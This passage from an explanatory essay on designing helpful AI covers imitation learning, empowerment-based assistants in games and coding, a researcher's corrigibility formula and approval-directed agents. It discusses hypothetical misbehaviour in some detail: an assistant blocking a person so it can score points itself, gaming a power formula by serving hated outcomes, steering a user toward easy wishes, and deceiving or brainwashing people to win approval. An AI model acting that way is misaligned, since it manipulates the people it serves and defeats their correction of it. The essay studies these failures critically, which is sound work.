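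The trapped person suffers because the machine copying them doesn't use its greater strength. In Minecraft, the assistant and the player have the same abilities, but an assistant that imitates an expert helper still does badly. The expert's moves depend on what the expert has worked out about the plan, and a machine can't reproduce them well unless it can work out the same things.

The comparison puts imitation at somewhat of a disadvantage. The recordings came from 18 building sessions, and the expert helped in only half of them, while AssistanceZero could practise as much as it needed in simulation. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. Wrong guesses also did little harm, because a misplaced block loses one point and anyone can remove it. In a fire, a helper that opened doors as freely as this one placed blocks could kill people.

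A small change in how a helper is scored can make it dangerous. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make learning easier by rewarding an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They note that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

### Helping without guessing the goal

A machine can avoid misreading a person's goal by helping them without inferring it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, or how much their actions affect what happens later. It measures empowerment by the mutual information $I(a^H; s^+)$, which is how much an observer learns about a later situation $s^+$ from seeing the person's action $a^H$.

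The person trapped by the weight has almost no empowerment, because the exit stays blocked whether they push or rest. If the machine moves the weight, they can choose to leave or stay, and that choice carries up to 1 bit of information about where they end up. This gives the machine a reason to move the weight even if it doesn't know why the person was pushing, or if the person is lying still. If it knows about the fire, it also has a reason to keep the stuck door shut, because a person who burns to death has no more choices.

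The 2024 version counts the choices a person actually makes, so if somebody is 99% likely to walk out of the open exit, their action carries only 0.08 bits, less than that of a person choosing at random between two empty rooms. Escaping should still score higher in the long run, because the method adds up the person's influence over future steps, and a person who dies has no further influence.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook rather than real people. In a cramped kitchen, the empowering assistant scored an average of 91, while one that inferred the cook's goal averaged 39. The empowering assistant also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69 in the cramped kitchen, so the goal-inferring assistant was a weak baseline there.

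People sometimes want things that leave them with fewer options. In the paper's example, a couple who have a child can no longer go on holiday wherever they like. In a fire, a parent may want to go back in for a child, and a machine that maximised the parent's future choices would hold them back. The designer must also decide whose options count, because opening one person's exit may let smoke into another's room. According to the paper, reversing the sign of the objective would produce a machine that makes somebody powerless, such as a political opponent.

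Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapt the idea to programming assistants. These often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They pick the longest continuation that a language model finds sufficiently likely, which means the largest number of tokens (words or parts of words), $k$, for which

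$$P(\text{next } k \text{ tokens} \mid \text{code so far}) > \tau$$

The designer chooses the threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold gives longer suggestions and more chances to decide something on the programmer's behalf.

The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they accepted. The method trains on code that people have already written, so it needs no user ratings.

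For the same reason, it is a form of imitation with a rule about when to stop. It saves people the trouble of doing what they were going to do anyway. That is useful to a programmer who could have typed the code, but the trapped person needs something done that they could not do themselves.

### Power, and orders that are easy to follow

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed using empowerment for a narrower purpose, which is to make machines corrigible. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. Harms proposed building a machine whose only aim is to empower a particular person to find and fix its flaws. This would include keeping that person informed and not manipulating them.

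He also tried to define power mathematically. Roughly, it is how much better things turn out, by a person's own values, when they act on those values than when they act on somebody else's. He illustrated this with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always obey, it rises to about 57.

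Then the servants stop listening to her orders and infer her favourite food from her body language. She gets pizza every time, but her power is zero, because the food would be the same whatever she ordered. A perfect goal-inferring helper would leave its user equally powerless. Someone in a burning building would gladly accept that for a few minutes, but might not want to live that way all the time.

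In 2025 Harms reported a serious flaw in his formula. The formula subtracts one expected value from another, so a machine can raise the result by lowering the second. The machine can obey orders that don't match the values of the person giving them, which occur mostly in the imagined cases the formula uses for comparison. When an order does match the person's values, as it usually does in real life, the machine can produce something almost everyone would hate.

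Suppose the queen always orders her favourite and the servants always obey. The first value is then 80 and the second is about 13, so her power, the difference between them, is about 67. Now suppose the servants serve a revolting dish worth −100 whenever an order matches the tastes of the person giving it. The first value pairs the queen's order with randomly drawn tastes, which match it a third of the time, so it falls to 20. In the second value every order matches, so it falls to −100. Her power by this formula rises to 120, even though she is now always served the revolting dish. Harms abandoned the formula, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim.

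A reader of his proposal had raised another worry, which applies to any machine that infers wants from actions. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others. If pizza is the easiest dish to make, the servants could get the queen to order it no matter what she would like to eat, without changing her tastes. Harms answered that the servants would get no credit for this under his measure, since an order that no longer depends on her values gives her no power.

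Without some such safeguard, a machine could do the same to the trapped person. It could tell them, truthfully, that they will never move the weight by themselves and should save their breath. If they then lie down, the machine could infer that they want to rest, a wish that is easy to satisfy, and leave them on the floor. An assistance game rules this out in principle because it scores the machine on the person's real goal. In practice, the machine has only its evidence about that goal, so it needs a good enough model of people to recognise that someone who lies down on its advice still wants to get out.

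### Judging the plan before carrying it out

In a 2026 post, one AI safety researcher defends approval-directed agents, which take the action their user would most approve of, as a possible answer to manipulation. According to the post, a machine that tries to obtain approval later has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person, because a brainwashed person may approve of anything. If the machine instead judges each plan by what the person would think of it now, it will reject brainwashing, because the person hasn't yet been brainwashed and would be appalled. In the burning building, it would also reject a plan to talk the trapped person into lying down.

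According to the post, some people already work this way. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually admires at least one person who values honesty. He would love that person's good opinion but won't lie to win it, even if he is sure he would get away with it. The lie would please the real person later, but it disgusts the version of that person he imagines while considering it, so he drops the plan.

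The author offers no method for building such a machine and sees two large obstacles. First, a machine considers too many plans to ask a real person about each one, so it needs a learned model of that person, and the model may be wrong. One reader doubted that anything would correct the model if its approval drifted away from what is good. Second, the model is limited by what the person knows, so it can't judge a plan that relies on ideas the person has never encountered.
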